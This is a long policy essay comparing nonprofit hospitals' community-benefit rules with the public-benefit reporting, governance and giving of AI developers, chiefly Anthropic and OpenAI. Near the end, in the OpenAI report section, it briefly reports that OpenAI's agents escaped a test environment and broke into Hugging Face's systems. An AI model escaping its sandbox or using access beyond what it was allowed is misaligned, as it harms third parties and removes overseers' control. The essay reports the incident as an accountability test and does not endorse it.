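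Of these cases, only Provena depended largely on how much benefit the public received. Judges seem more comfortable asking where a hospital's money goes, perhaps because they can answer that from contracts and accounts without deciding how much charity is enough. Where the money goes matters, but a hospital could pay its executives modest fixed salaries and still provide very little free care.

Towns and school districts also have a financial reason to challenge a hospital's property tax exemption. Unlike the low-income plaintiffs in the Eastern Kentucky case, who could not show that the federal tax rule had harmed them, they can state exactly how much they lose when a hospital pays no property tax, and they collect the money if they win. This incentive helps enforcement, but it may also lead them to challenge hospitals with valuable property instead of those that perform poorly.

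### State spending rules

Several states have set a minimum amount of charity care or community benefit that hospitals must provide. Zare and Anderson list Illinois, Nevada, Oregon, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Texas and Utah. They add that no state makes meeting the minimum a condition of keeping the tax exemption, but at least Texas and Illinois do so for state or local exemptions. The claim would be correct if they meant only the federal exemption, which states do not control.

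The Congressional Research Service summarises Texas's 1993 law as requiring hospitals to spend 5% of net patient revenue on community benefits, including 4% on charity care. The statute, quoted in the *Texas Law Review* note, is looser because it gives hospitals three ways to qualify. A hospital can meet the 5% and 4% minimums, or it can provide charity care and government-sponsored care for the poor worth at least as much as its tax benefits, excluding federal income tax. If it can do neither, it can still argue that the care it provides is reasonable given the community's needs, its own resources and its tax benefits. This last option has much of the same vagueness as the federal standard.

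Illinois passed its law in 2012, in response to Provena. A hospital qualifies for a property tax exemption if the value of certain services is at least as much as its estimated property tax bill. The services include charity care and support for Medicaid and other programmes for people on low incomes. The legislature accepted the court's comparison of benefit with tax, but counted Medicaid losses, which the court had refused to count. The Provena hospital's charity care had fallen short of its property tax by less than $270,000, so a fairly small credit for Medicaid would have been enough for it to pass.

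Under a 2019 law, Oregon's health authority sets a spending floor for each hospital or hospital system based on its finances and past spending. Setting floors individually lets the state require more of a rich hospital than of a struggling one, but basing them partly on past spending could reward a hospital that has always spent little with a lower floor. The tax exemption does not depend on meeting the floor.

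| State | Minimum | Condition of a tax exemption? |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 5% of net patient revenue, or the value of certain tax benefits, or a reasonable amount | Yes |
| Illinois | The hospital's estimated property tax | Yes |
| Oregon | A floor set for each hospital or system | No |

The hypothetical hospital with a $25 million exemption would easily meet the Texas and Illinois rules if its net patient revenue were $400 million. It spends $10 million on charity care and loses $20 million on Medicaid, and its total community benefit is $40 million. Texas would require $20 million of community benefit, including $16 million of charity care and government-sponsored care for the poor. Illinois would require it to match only its property tax, which would be around $5 million if, as in the *JAMA* estimate, property tax makes up about a fifth of the exemption's total value. The hospital's charity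 care is twice that amount, but less than half of the full exemption.

### Whether the minimums raised spending

The *Texas Law Review* note calls the Texas law a success and recommends a federal minimum. It reports that nonprofit hospitals in Texas provide charity care equal to 8.1% of their expenses on average, compared with 2.4% nationally. In 2022 they provided $2.4 billion, 32% more than the law required.

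These figures do not show that the law caused the spending. The note reports that 21.7% of adults in Texas had no health insurance in 2023, the highest rate in the country, and that the state has not expanded Medicaid. Hospitals there would probably provide more charity care than average even without a minimum. The 32% surplus also suggests that the minimum is too low to affect what many hospitals do.

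Kennedy and colleagues ran a better test in a 2010 study in the *Journal of Accounting and Public Policy*, comparing hospitals before and after the law. They found that hospitals below the minimum tended to increase their charity care, while hospitals above it tended to cut back. Suppose one hospital spends 2% of its revenue on charity care and another of the same size spends 8%. If the state sets a minimum of 4% and both hospitals move to it, the first hospital's patients gain, but total spending on charity care falls by a fifth.

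Minimums can still be useful. A state might accept a lower total if its main concern is a poor district where the only hospital gives almost nothing away. But the state should expect a minimum to reduce the differences between hospitals more reliably than it raises the average.

Minimums also influence what hospitals spend money on. TIGTA cites researchers who warn that hospitals would focus on activities that count toward a quota instead of those their communities most need. A high minimum could also harm hospitals that are already close to failing. The Congressional Research Service mentions one possible solution: applying the minimum only to hospitals with enough profit to meet it.

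### The trouble with an all-or-nothing penalty

The IRS cannot fine a hospital for providing too little community benefit. It can only revoke the hospital's tax exemption or leave it in place. Revocation would cost the hospital money, but it would also end the hospital's duties under section 501(r), which apply only to exempt hospitals. The hospital's poorest patients could then lose the protections those duties provide, so an official who wanted to help them would have good reason not to revoke the exemption.

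The other obvious explanation for the lack of revocations is that the standard is vague, so the IRS would struggle to prove in court that a hospital had broken it. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the section 501(r) duties are fairly clear and the IRS has still revoked a hospital's exemption under them only when the hospital didn't mind losing it. The IRS has been much more willing to use smaller measures, such as the excise tax on 40 hospitals and the compliance checks that most often end in a correction.

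A property tax dispute can also end somewhere between no penalty and one that ruins the hospital. Morristown Medical Center, for example, paid a settlement and continued treating patients. Federal law could similarly charge a hospital for any shortfall in the benefit it owes the public. A hospital that owed $25 million of benefit and provided $22 million would then pay $3 million.

H.R. 3019 would require hospitals to spend at least the value of their tax exemptions, adding this to section 501(r) as a further condition of the exemption. The bill would give the IRS a spending minimum to enforce, which it now lacks, but a hospital that missed the minimum by 1% would formally risk the same penalty as one that spent nothing.

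## What AI developers report about their own public benefit

Every nonprofit hospital in the United States fills in the same federal form, so outsiders can at least compare hospitals line by line. AI developers that are public benefit corporations (PBCs) have no such form. Each PBC's board chooses the goals, measures and evidence, then judges how well the company did.

### What the law requires

A Delaware PBC must give its stockholders a statement at least every two years. The statement must set out the board's objectives for promoting the public benefit and the interests of people the company affects, and the standards the board uses to measure progress. It must also give factual information based on those standards and assess how well the company met its objectives. A company can choose to commit, in its charter or bylaws, to reporting more often, publishing the statement, or using an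 outside organisation's standard or certification.

Formally, this statement requires more than Schedule H does, since a hospital mostly has to report what it spent. But the board sets both the objectives and the standards for measuring them. If it chose "wider access to AI" as an objective and the number of users as the standard, it could report success in any year the business grew. The law sets no fine for a late or empty statement. Only stockholders are entitled to see the statement, so outsiders may not know whether a company wrote one.

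Many other states follow a model law, stricter than Delaware's, that requires an annual public report measured against a third party's standard. Compliance was poor at first. J. Haskell Murray, a law professor, found in *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015) that fewer than 10% of the benefit corporations he examined had published the required report. Most benefit corporations are small private companies that few outsiders follow, so the large AI developers will probably do better. But there is little precedent for companies of their size. Ortutay noted shortly before Anthropic's listing that the few PBCs with publicly traded shares were all much smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI.

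OpenAI has a stricter reporting duty than Delaware law imposes. In its October 2025 restructuring agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it promised to publish a report at least once a year that demonstrates progress towards its mission.

### Anthropic's five pillars

Delaware law does not require Anthropic to publish anything, but the company has released its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) and plans to publish one every year. In the foreword, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, writes that the company has made significant progress but adds, "I wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". Anthropic then assesses its work over twelve pages under five headings, which it calls pillars and defines on a web page titled *Public Benefit Report*.

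| Pillar | What Anthropic means by it |
|---|---|
| The technical problems of AI safety are solved | Developers can build and release powerful AI without severe, irreversible harm |
| AI safety is a universal practice backstopped by law | Developers everywhere follow safe practices, which industry norms sustain and regulators enforce |
| AI strengthens democracy and global stability | Democracies lead in AI and use it to serve the public and promote peace |
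| AI expands prosperity and human flourishing | Unprecedented economic growth lets every person pursue a good life |
| AI's benefits are shared by everyone | The benefits reach people everywhere, and so do the opportunities |

The pillars are goals, although the first could be read as a claim that the goal has already been met. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) has a section headed "The Technical Problems of AI Safety Are Not Solved". The pillars are more useful than the charter because a reader can disagree with them, whereas "the long-term benefit of humanity" could mean almost anything. For instance, a lead for democracies might mainly benefit the people who live in them rather than everyone. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in staying ahead of its Chinese rivals, so the third pillar deserves more scrutiny than the others.

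The pillars are weak tests. Their definitions include no dates or quantities, and they describe the state of the whole world, which depends on governments, other developers and luck as well as on Anthropic. If every US state passed a strong AI safety law next year, Anthropic could fairly record progress on the second pillar, but it would deserve credit only for laws that would have failed, or been weaker, without its support. Amodei acknowledges part of this problem, writing that the company controls results directly in some areas and depends on partners in others.

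Six of the twelve pages cover the two safety pillars. That emphasis fits the mission, but it means half of the assessment concerns harms the company hopes to prevent, and prevented harms are the hardest benefits to count.

### Eight claims from the foreword

Amodei's foreword contains the examples that Anthropic chose to put first. The table classifies eight of them as inputs, outputs or outcomes, and lists any baseline, target or outside check mentioned in the foreword or published elsewhere by Anthropic.

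| Claim | Kind | Baseline | Target or outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude designed new protein binders, an early step in making drugs | Output | A specialist usually needs weeks or months; no time given for Claude | None |
| The World Health Organization's Africa office writes its Ebola situation report in under an hour | Output | Up to a full day before | No target; the WHO could confirm it |
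| Vaccine experts compare proposed vaccines faster | Output | "A fraction of the time", with no figures | None |
| Dashboards in Burkina Faso flagged a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases | Output | None | No target; the International Rescue Committee could confirm it |
| The same dashboards showed that few pregnant patients gave birth with a health worker present | Output | None yet | As above |
| Claude found more than 33,000 serious software flaws | Output | None | No target; outside firms check some of the findings |
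| 81,000 users described what they want from AI | Output (survey answers) | None | None |
| A worker in Colombia cooked with their mother instead of finishing tasks | Outcome | The worker's own account | None |

The only outcome on the list is an anecdote about one person. Of the claims about outputs, the Ebola claim is the strongest because it compares the same task before and after and names an organisation that could contradict it. However, it does not show any effect on the outbreak. If the office saves seven hours of staff time but health teams receive the report on the same day as before, patients may not benefit.

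The figures on childbirth are the most promising. More than 6,000 women came to the clinics for prenatal care, and 1,762 of them, less than 30%, gave birth with a health worker present. Claude did not cause or close that gap, and some of it may come from incomplete records or from women who had not yet given birth. The team is investigating, and the figure could serve as a baseline. If the share rose to half by next year, Anthropic could report a change in people's lives, but it would still need a comparison with similar clinics to show that the dashboards had contributed.

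The survey is weak evidence of benefit. It covers people in 159 countries, but all of them use Claude, so it leaves out anyone who lost work to AI and never used the product. Respondents also reported what they wanted rather than what they got.

The foreword reports results but not spending, the reverse of Schedule H. A reader can't tell what share of Anthropic's resources went into these projects or whether the projects are typical. Readers would have the same problem with a hospital that described only its eight best recoveries.

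Some of the examples also just describe people enjoying the product. A lawyer in India began reading *Hamlet*, and a software engineer in Germany built a modification for a video game. These are real benefits, and Delaware's definition is broad enough to include them. But the IRS gives a hospital no community benefit credit for curing patients who pay in full, because any hospital would do that. Google DeepMind has no binding mission, and its customers presumably read Shakespeare with its models too.

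### The 33,000 security flaws

Amodei writes that people defending computer systems used Claude to find more than 33,000 critical- and high-severity flaws in widely used software "before attackers could exploit them". These discoveries made users safer only where the flaw was real, someone reported it to the software's maintainers, the maintainers wrote a fix, and users installed it.

Anthropic publishes figures on some of these steps for open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) defines a "candidate" as any crash or suspected flaw that Claude produces, before anyone has checked it. Outside security firms check the candidates and privately notify the software's maintainers of the real flaws, so that they have time to write a fix before the details become public. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects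 and knew of fixes for 629 of the flaws, about 12%.

The security firm VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger and counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026). About 4% of these flaws were marked as fixed.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
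| Found, critical or high severity (foreword) | More than 33,000 |
| Reported to open-source maintainers | 5,087 |
| Fixed, by Anthropic's count | 629 |
| Fixed, by VulnCheck's count | 217 |
| Would have led to a successful attack | Unknown |

VulnCheck's two figures add up to 5,083, almost exactly Anthropic's total, so the two organizations probably counted the same flaws but disagree about how many have fixes. They may disagree because Anthropic publishes the details of a flaw only after its disclosure window closes, and so may know of fixes that outsiders can't see yet. By either count, most of the flaws Anthropic has reported are still open.

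Dividing 629 by 33,000 gives just under 2%, which is not a reliable estimate of the share of the foreword's flaws that have been fixed, because the two figures cover different software. The 33,000 include flaws outside open-source code, and a company that used Claude to find flaws in its own products could fix them without any appearing on the dashboard. The dashboard may also include some less serious flaws, since Anthropic puts severe ones first but does not limit itself to them. The true share could therefore be much higher than 2%, and Anthropic could establish it by publishing how many of the 33,000 have been fixed.

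A low share of fixed flaws may not be Anthropic's fault, because many maintainers are volunteers and some of the reports are recent. A fairer measure would count only flaws that maintainers have known about for at least six months.

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding software flaws, found 10,000 critical ones in one month, according to TNW's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This count is a poor measure of progress because Anthropic and its partners can raise it by scanning more code. If maintainers are already behind on fixes, finding another 10,000 flaws may add little protection until someone helps fix them.

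Claude's contribution also depends on whether others would have found the flaws, and when. If another developer's model would have found a flaw a month later, Claude gave a month's extra warning. That could matter a great deal if attackers were about to find the flaw, but hardly at all if nobody would have used it.

### The trustees' commentary

The report ends with two pages of commentary from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic (2026) describes the trustees as independent of its management and investors. In July they appointed Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. A trustee with a reputation to protect has some reason to object to a misleading report. Hospitals' Schedule H filings include no equivalent commentary.

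A commentary is still much weaker than an audit. Readers can learn from it what the trustees think of the company's progress, but the trustees could not confirm a figure such as the 33,000 without access to the underlying records and time to go through them. The trustees are also partly responsible for the results, since they help choose the board.

The Trust has more power over Anthropic's reports on the risks from its models. TNW writes that the Trust can now demand an outside audit of these reports but had not asked for one. The reports contain bad news, including the lapse in TNW's headline, of a kind missing from the examples in the foreword. TNW adds that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. If so, Anthropic's willingness to disclose its failures may be a better example of incremental benefit than most of the successes Amodei describes, because a similar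 company without the mission could have kept its failures private.

### Benefits that also make money

Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains why the company does most of its mission work inside the business. Safety research, applied biomedical research, and discounts for nonprofits and scientific institutions have both commercial and public value. The founders have held this view from the start. Morley and colleagues write that the founders believe safety and social benefit "go hand in hand" with profits, and that Anthropic can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales.

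If the founders are right, that helps the public, because the company has a reason to keep doing good when money is tight. But the incremental benefit is then harder to identify, because an ordinary company might also do work that pays for itself.

Two of the Schedule H rules would transfer fairly easily to AI developers. One counts research only if the results are public, and the other subtracts the revenue an activity brings in. Suppose an AI developer offers a nonprofit a subscription for $25 instead of the usual $100, and the service costs $20 to provide. The developer could advertise a $75 gift, but under the logic of Schedule H the benefit would count as zero because the developer made a $5 profit.

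*Anthropic expands AI support for nonprofits as it files to sell shares* (Gamboa, 2026) describes a new version of this work, a Claude plugin that Anthropic developed with 30 nonprofits. Elizabeth Kelly, Anthropic's head of beneficial deployments, called it "so core to who we are as a public benefit corporation". The plugin may well be useful to charities, but it could also bring in customers, and a reader would need to know its costs and revenue to separate the public benefit from the commercial one.

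Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test comes when public benefit "becomes costly". She wondered whether Anthropic and OpenAI would loosen their models' restrictions as competition from less restricted Chinese models grows. Bella DeVaan of the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive think tank, told Gamboa that PBCs can be meaningful but that the federal government does not regulate corporations properly. Daniela Amodei answers such doubts by saying that PBC status helps outsiders understand Anthropic's intentions and "hold us accountable to them". PBC status does help outsiders understand those intentions, but holding Anthropic to account also requires information about what it gave up for public benefit.

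Some of that information came out in an online argument in October. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, had listed actions he thought conflicted with Anthropic's mission, including dropping its commitment to slow or stop development on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control, and sharing with Congress a draft bill that would override parts of state AI law. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, replied with a list of choices that had cost the company money: supporting SB 53, California's AI safety law, when regulation was unpopular; putting strict biological safeguards on its models; delaying the release of its Mythos model; and refusing to sell to companies based in China. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled some of Calvin's examples better, but defended dropping the commitment as necessary for flexibility.

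Mowshowitz, who reprinted the reply, agrees that the choices on Amodei's list were expensive. He also thinks that other considerations forced the company to make several of them, in ways that are not always obvious to the public. A choice the company had to make anyway is not an effect of its mission. Amodei's list is still better evidence of incremental benefit than the stories in the foreword, because a company interested only in profit would have had reason to avoid most of the items on it.

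Neither man gave a dollar figure for any of it. Anthropic could try, for example by estimating the revenue it lost by turning away Chinese companies. The value of a hospital's tax exemption is also an estimate.

### What Anthropic tells investors

Before selling shares to the public, a company must file a document describing its business and risks. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) puts the mission on the cover. The cover also explains the directors' balancing duty, so buyers have notice of it before they invest.

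The cover is less clear about who will protect the mission. It states that the Trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove directors who will make up a majority of the board. The word "generally" obscures the founders' probable say over the seat that creates the majority, so an investor who read only the cover would overestimate the Trust's independence.

Ortutay reports that experts say the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it is benefiting society. The filing therefore adds little to the five pillars that could be used to test whether it is.

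Mowshowitz read the filing closely and thinks Anthropic toned down its mission. He says the company mentions the risk of human extinction only briefly, treats making AI behave as intended as mostly ordinary engineering, and plays down how much it would sacrifice for safety. He thinks it wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible. He also thinks its core plan is to use AI to build better AI, which the company believes it must do to keep up with its rivals. That plan directly affects the first pillar, because faster progress leaves less time to solve the safety problems.

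The filing is better evidence than the public benefit report in one respect, because investors can sue over false statements that matter to the value of their shares, so lawyers will have checked its claims with some care. The risk of being sued gives the company a strong reason to explain how the mission might reduce profits, but much less reason to describe harm to people who own no shares. No regulator vouches for the contents either, and the cover carries the standard warning that none has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

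### OpenAI's first annual report

OpenAI's first public report was due around the end of October 2026, a year after the reorganisation. The company had not published it when the group Not For Private Gain reviewed its compliance in September, but the group expected the report soon.

The group's members come from two organisations that have criticised the reorganisation, Encode AI and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. They set out eight topics that the report should cover:

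- what OpenAI counts as a "safety and security" decision, since the nonprofit's approval rights depend on it
- when the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee has used its powers
- what staff, money and access to technology the committee has
- how the company informed the committee about safety incidents
- how directors who sit on both boards handle conflicts between them
- whether OpenAI still intends to stop competing with, and help, a safety-conscious rival that gets close to artificial general intelligence first
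- whether the nonprofit would keep its control if the company listed its shares
- how the board decides that a director is independent

All eight are about how OpenAI governs itself, a weakness they share with several of the IRS's 1969 factors. The group's focus is easier to justify than the IRS's was, because its list concerns whether the nonprofit really controls the company, and much of the evidence on that is private. For example, a company report could have disclosed that the committee had twice formally asked for a model's release to be delayed, but the public learned this only because the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

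The group also asks for specific numbers on the committee's resources, so that readers can track them from year to year. This is the only baseline on its list. Answers to all eight questions would still not show whether AI had benefited anyone, which is what the mission promises. The group expects the report to feature the nonprofit's grants prominently, and wants OpenAI to argue that the money is moving fast enough and going to the most important opportunities. That would be a start, but it would not show what the grants achieved.

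In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. How OpenAI covers this incident in its progress report would be a good indication of the report's honesty. OpenAI already has the material, because it published a technical report on the incident in August, and leaving it out would be a serious omission.

### The word "safely"

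US charities describe their missions on their annual tax returns, and OpenAI's nonprofit has changed its description. In its return for 2023, it said it aimed to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its return for 2024, it gave the mission it now shares with the company, which omits "safely" and the clause about money. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University, argued in The Conversation in February 2026 that the changes signalled that OpenAI was putting profits ahead of safety.

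A more innocent explanation is that the tax return was changed to match OpenAI's charter, a 2018 statement of principles that already used the shorter mission. Not For Private Gain, which is usually critical of OpenAI, rates the company as compliant with its promise to leave the mission unchanged in the reorganisation. Its complaint about wording is that OpenAI sometimes describes its mission as building artificial general intelligence, when the mission is to ensure that humanity benefits whether or not OpenAI builds it. The restructuring agreements also cover safety, and are more enforceable than wording on a tax return. Under them, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security questions.

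The missing word is therefore weak evidence about how OpenAI behaves. The clause about money was easier to check, since anyone could compare it with the company's fundraising. By 2024 OpenAI had taken billions of dollars from investors who expected a return, so deleting the clause made the description more accurate but also removed a standard that OpenAI was no longer meeting.

Anthropic's charter uses the word "responsibly" and has never used "safely". As a for-profit company, Anthropic does not file the public tax return that charities do, so Willison traced its wording through copies of its incorporation papers that Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, had obtained from the state of Delaware. Willison found them much less interesting than OpenAI's.

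## Money set aside for the public by AI developers

Charity care is the easiest part of a hospital's public benefit to count. For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent is the money it gives away. OpenAI's nonprofit parent owns about a quarter of the company, and Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares into a fund for public benefit. Together these holdings would be worth more than $200 billion on paper, but very little of it has reached anyone yet.

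### What the OpenAI Foundation owns and pays out

On 1 December 2026 the New York Times reported on the OpenAI Foundation's first tax return since the reorganisation. According to the extract in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), the Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million and ended it with about $167 billion. That total consists of $140.2 billion of stock in the company and rights to another $26.8 billion of shares. The Foundation now has more assets than any other US charity, including Harvard University and the hospitals affiliated with Kaiser Permanente. It awarded about $41 million in grants to more than 200 organisations in 2025.

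Those grants equal 0.02% of the year-end assets, but the Foundation received its stock only at the end of October, so 2026 is a fairer test. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor (2026) wrote in March that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in life sciences, jobs, protection against AI's risks, and community programmes.

The Foundation appears to be ahead of that schedule. TMTPost's Chinese news brief of 4 December, *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, reports that the Foundation had approved $1 billion of grants in the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. The brief attributes these figures to the tax return, which can't be right because the return covers 2025. They more likely came from the Foundation itself.

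| | Amount | Share of $167 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment to health and AI resilience | $25 billion | 15% |
| Planned spending, year from March 2026 | At least $1 billion | 0.6% |
| Grants approved in eight months of 2026 | $1 billion | 0.6% |
| Grants paid in those months | Several hundred million dollars | Less than 0.6% |
| A 5% payout, for comparison | $8.4 billion a year | 5% |

Some of the $1 billion counts towards the $25 billion. Taylor's update gives no date by which the Foundation will have spent the full $25 billion, which would take 25 years at $1 billion a year.

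### The 5% benchmark

Not For Private Gain points out that $1 billion is less than 1% of the OpenAI Foundation's stake, which the group valued at close to $200 billion in September. US law requires a *private foundation*, usually a charity funded by one family or company, to pay out about 5% of its investments each year. A 5% payout on the OpenAI Foundation's stake would be about $10 billion a year.

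The 5% minimum does not apply to the Foundation. The New York Times describes it as "not private", which makes it a public charity, the same legal category as nonprofit hospitals. But 5% is still a reasonable benchmark, because the rule is meant to stop donors from getting tax relief on money that a charity then keeps indefinitely. An endowment made up of one company's stock raises a similar worry.

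The Foundation has some good reasons to go slowly. OpenAI's shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so the Foundation can't sell them whenever it needs cash, and selling $10 billion of them every year might lower the price of the rest. It is also a new grant-maker, which made its first full-time hires in March and still had no chief executive in September. If it had had a budget of $8 billion, it might have wasted much of the money. Its shares have also gained value while it has waited, rising from about $130 billion at the reorganisation to close to $200 billion less than a year later.

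Selling the stock should become easier if OpenAI lists its shares, which it reportedly plans to do in 2027 or sooner. Investors bought nearly $120 billion of stock in Anthropic's offering and the private sale alongside it, according to Zinner, so the Foundation could probably find buyers for $10 billion of OpenAI stock a year. It could also sell the stock without losing its power over the company's board, which its special Class N share would preserve.

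The Foundation also has an unusual reason to give soon. Not For Private Gain notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expects the company to have a system he would call artificial general intelligence by the end of 2026. If he is right, grants that prepare society for such systems will do more good now than in ten years, even if the Foundation has more to give by then.

### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

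Anthropic announced its Public Benefit Fund on 18 October 2026. If stockholders approve, the company will commit 5% of its shares, and its board can add another 2% for every 50% increase in the company's value above a set baseline. Anthropic listed a month later at a value of $1.5 trillion, at which 5% would be worth $75 billion. Investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May (Anthropic, 2026). If that is the baseline, the listing value was more than 50% above it, which would have let the board add the first 2%.

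The formula can be read in two ways. Suppose the baseline is $1 trillion and the company grows to $3 trillion. If each step is half of the baseline, the company has passed four steps, and the board could raise the Fund's share to 13%, or $390 billion. If each step is 50% above the last one, the thresholds are $1.5 trillion, $2.25 trillion and about $3.4 trillion. The company has passed only two of these, so the board could raise the share to 9%, or $270 billion. The board could also add nothing and leave the Fund with 5%, or $150 billion.

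As of 21 October, stockholders had not yet approved the plan and Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the Fund or receive its money, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). It is unclear whether stockholders have approved the plan since, or whether the Fund has spent anything. If the vote takes place after the listing and needs only a simple majority, the founders could approve the plan alone with their 50.1% of the general vote.

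Anthropic wholly owns the Fund, which is a limited liability company rather than a charity. It chose this form so it could switch between kinds of giving, such as large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people. Anthropic says job losses from AI, for example, may need bolder approaches than the $200 million it has already committed to studying and addressing AI's economic effects. It has ruled out using the Fund's shares for lobbying or political giving.

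This flexibility makes the Fund harder to check. A charity must keep its assets for charitable purposes and file a public tax return, which is how outsiders know about the OpenAI Foundation's $41 million of grants. Shares that Anthropic places in its own subsidiary in effect still belong to Anthropic. The public gains nothing until the Fund sells them or gives them away, and a future board could take them back unless the Fund's founding documents prevent it.

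Anthropic made the announcement while it was preparing for a record-breaking share offering and public reactions to AI were growing more negative (Rao, 2026, *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*). Money pledged for publicity is just as useful to the people who receive it. But the board's decisions about the extra 2% will be better evidence of the company's priorities than the original announcement, because the board will make them when the company has less need to impress new investors.

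### Counting the gifts

Anthropic says that the Fund and earlier pledges would together commit roughly 20% of its shares to public benefit, according to EconoTimes. About three quarters of that therefore comes from the earlier pledges. These presumably include the promise by Anthropic's seven founders to donate 80% of their wealth, reported by Fortune (2026). Their donations could become enormous, but they would come from the founders rather than the company. For much the same reason, a hospital can't count volunteering that its employees do in their own time when it fills out Schedule H.

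Gifts of shares are also hard to measure because their value can change without anyone giving or receiving anything. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, and they closed at $88.91 on 20 November. That 7% rise would have added about $5 billion to a 5% stake, about five times what the OpenAI Foundation plans to spend in a year. Rising share prices can also make a donor look less generous. A $1 billion budget is 0.7% of the $140 billion of stock the Foundation held at the end of 2025, but it would be only 0.5% if that stock rose to $200 billion.

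AI developers also give away their products, and these gifts, like hospitals' charity care, can be valued at list price or at cost. Anthropic's Claude Corps programme pays fellows to work at host organisations. It also gives at least 400 of these organisations a $10,000 grant, for a total of at least $4 million, and free credits for using Claude. If the credits were worth another $4 million at list price but cost Anthropic $1 million to provide, the gifts to the hosts would total at least $8 million at list price and at least $5 million at cost. Hospitals have to report charity care at cost, and the same rule would work for donated credits.

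Gifts that a company might have made without a charity are the hardest to assess. In June the OpenAI Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that will help American workers adapt to AI. Not For Private Gain notes that other founding partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic, appeared to be contributing from their ordinary corporate funds. This is unusually good evidence about incremental benefit, because it suggests OpenAI would also have had business reasons to pay for the project.

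If OpenAI would have funded the same work without the Foundation's gift, the gift mostly helps the company's other investors. Suppose the gift is $50 million. If the company had paid, the Foundation would have borne $13 million of the cost through its 26% stake. By paying the full amount, the Foundation saves the other owners $37 million and has that much less for grants that no company would make.

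A much larger transfer may depend on the same choice. OpenAI has proposed that several AI companies each give the US government a 5% stake, and Not For Private Gain says OpenAI hasn't clarified where its shares would come from. If OpenAI issued new shares, every owner's stake would shrink by the same proportion, and the Foundation's would fall from 26% to 24.7%. If the Foundation supplied all the shares, its stake would fall to 21% and the other investors' stakes would stay the same.

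Some of the Foundation's safety work raises a milder version of this concern. The Foundation plans to make AI tools safe for children and support tests of AI models, but OpenAI should be paying for both in its own products. However, Taylor describes the testing as independent, and researchers are more believable if the company does not employ them. A grant for an independent study of several companies' models probably adds more than a grant for OpenAI's own product testing.

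### What the public gave OpenAI

OpenAI's operating company is not tax-exempt, but the nonprofit that started it was, and its donors could deduct their gifts. OpenAI has said those donations totaled about $130 million. At the 23% rate that the Lown Institute uses for hospital donors, the deductions would have cost the government about $30 million. The cost could be nearer $50 million, because rich donors' deductions save them tax at higher rates. The nonprofit's exemption from income tax was probably worth little, since a research laboratory that spends what it receives has no profit to tax.

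The $41 million of grants in 2025 would roughly repay the public under the kind of accounting used for hospitals. That accounting is far too generous to OpenAI because it omits the most valuable thing the public had, a claim on the charity's assets. Before the reorganisation, OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the business and was entitled to the profits left after investors reached a cap on their returns. It gave up that entitlement for ordinary stock. The nonprofit's $167 billion of stock is therefore payment for something it already owned and should not be counted as a gift from OpenAI.

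Whether the nonprofit got a fair price depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose the caps on investors' returns totaled $1 trillion and the company will end up worth either $500 billion or $20 trillion.

| Final value of OpenAI | Nonprofit's share with caps | Nonprofit's share with 26% of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $20 trillion | $19 trillion | $5.2 trillion |

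The two arrangements are worth the same on average if the chance of the higher value is just under 1%. At 5%, the old arrangement is worth $950 billion and the stock about $384 billion. These figures are invented and ignore the Foundation's rights to more shares, but they illustrate why the deal is awkward for OpenAI to defend. Anyone who believes the company's own predictions should think the public got a bad deal, while it should look good to people who doubt that AI will transform the economy.

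Not For Private Gain considers the restructuring a major loss for the public, partly because it removed the caps, though the group accepts that the stock lets the nonprofit start spending sooner. OpenAI could reply that investors would not have put in enough money under the old rules. If so, the $19 trillion was never available, and 26% of a well-funded company may be worth more than everything above the caps at a struggling one.

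The OpenAI Foundation must use its assets for charity in any case. Anthropic began as a company, so the public had no similar claim on it, and stockholders would bear the cost of its Fund. If the Fund pays out, a dollar from it will therefore be better evidence of incremental benefit than a dollar from the Foundation. Even so, not all of the Fund's spending would count as incremental, because ordinary companies such as Amazon and Microsoft also donate.

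### Whether giving is the right measure

Neither company's mission is to give money away. In Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Taylor testified that OpenAI's nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part that "ensures safety". The group Not For Private Gain objects that this description leaves out the nonprofit's duty to oversee the company. Because of that duty, the group argues, the nonprofit can't fulfil its purpose through spending alone.

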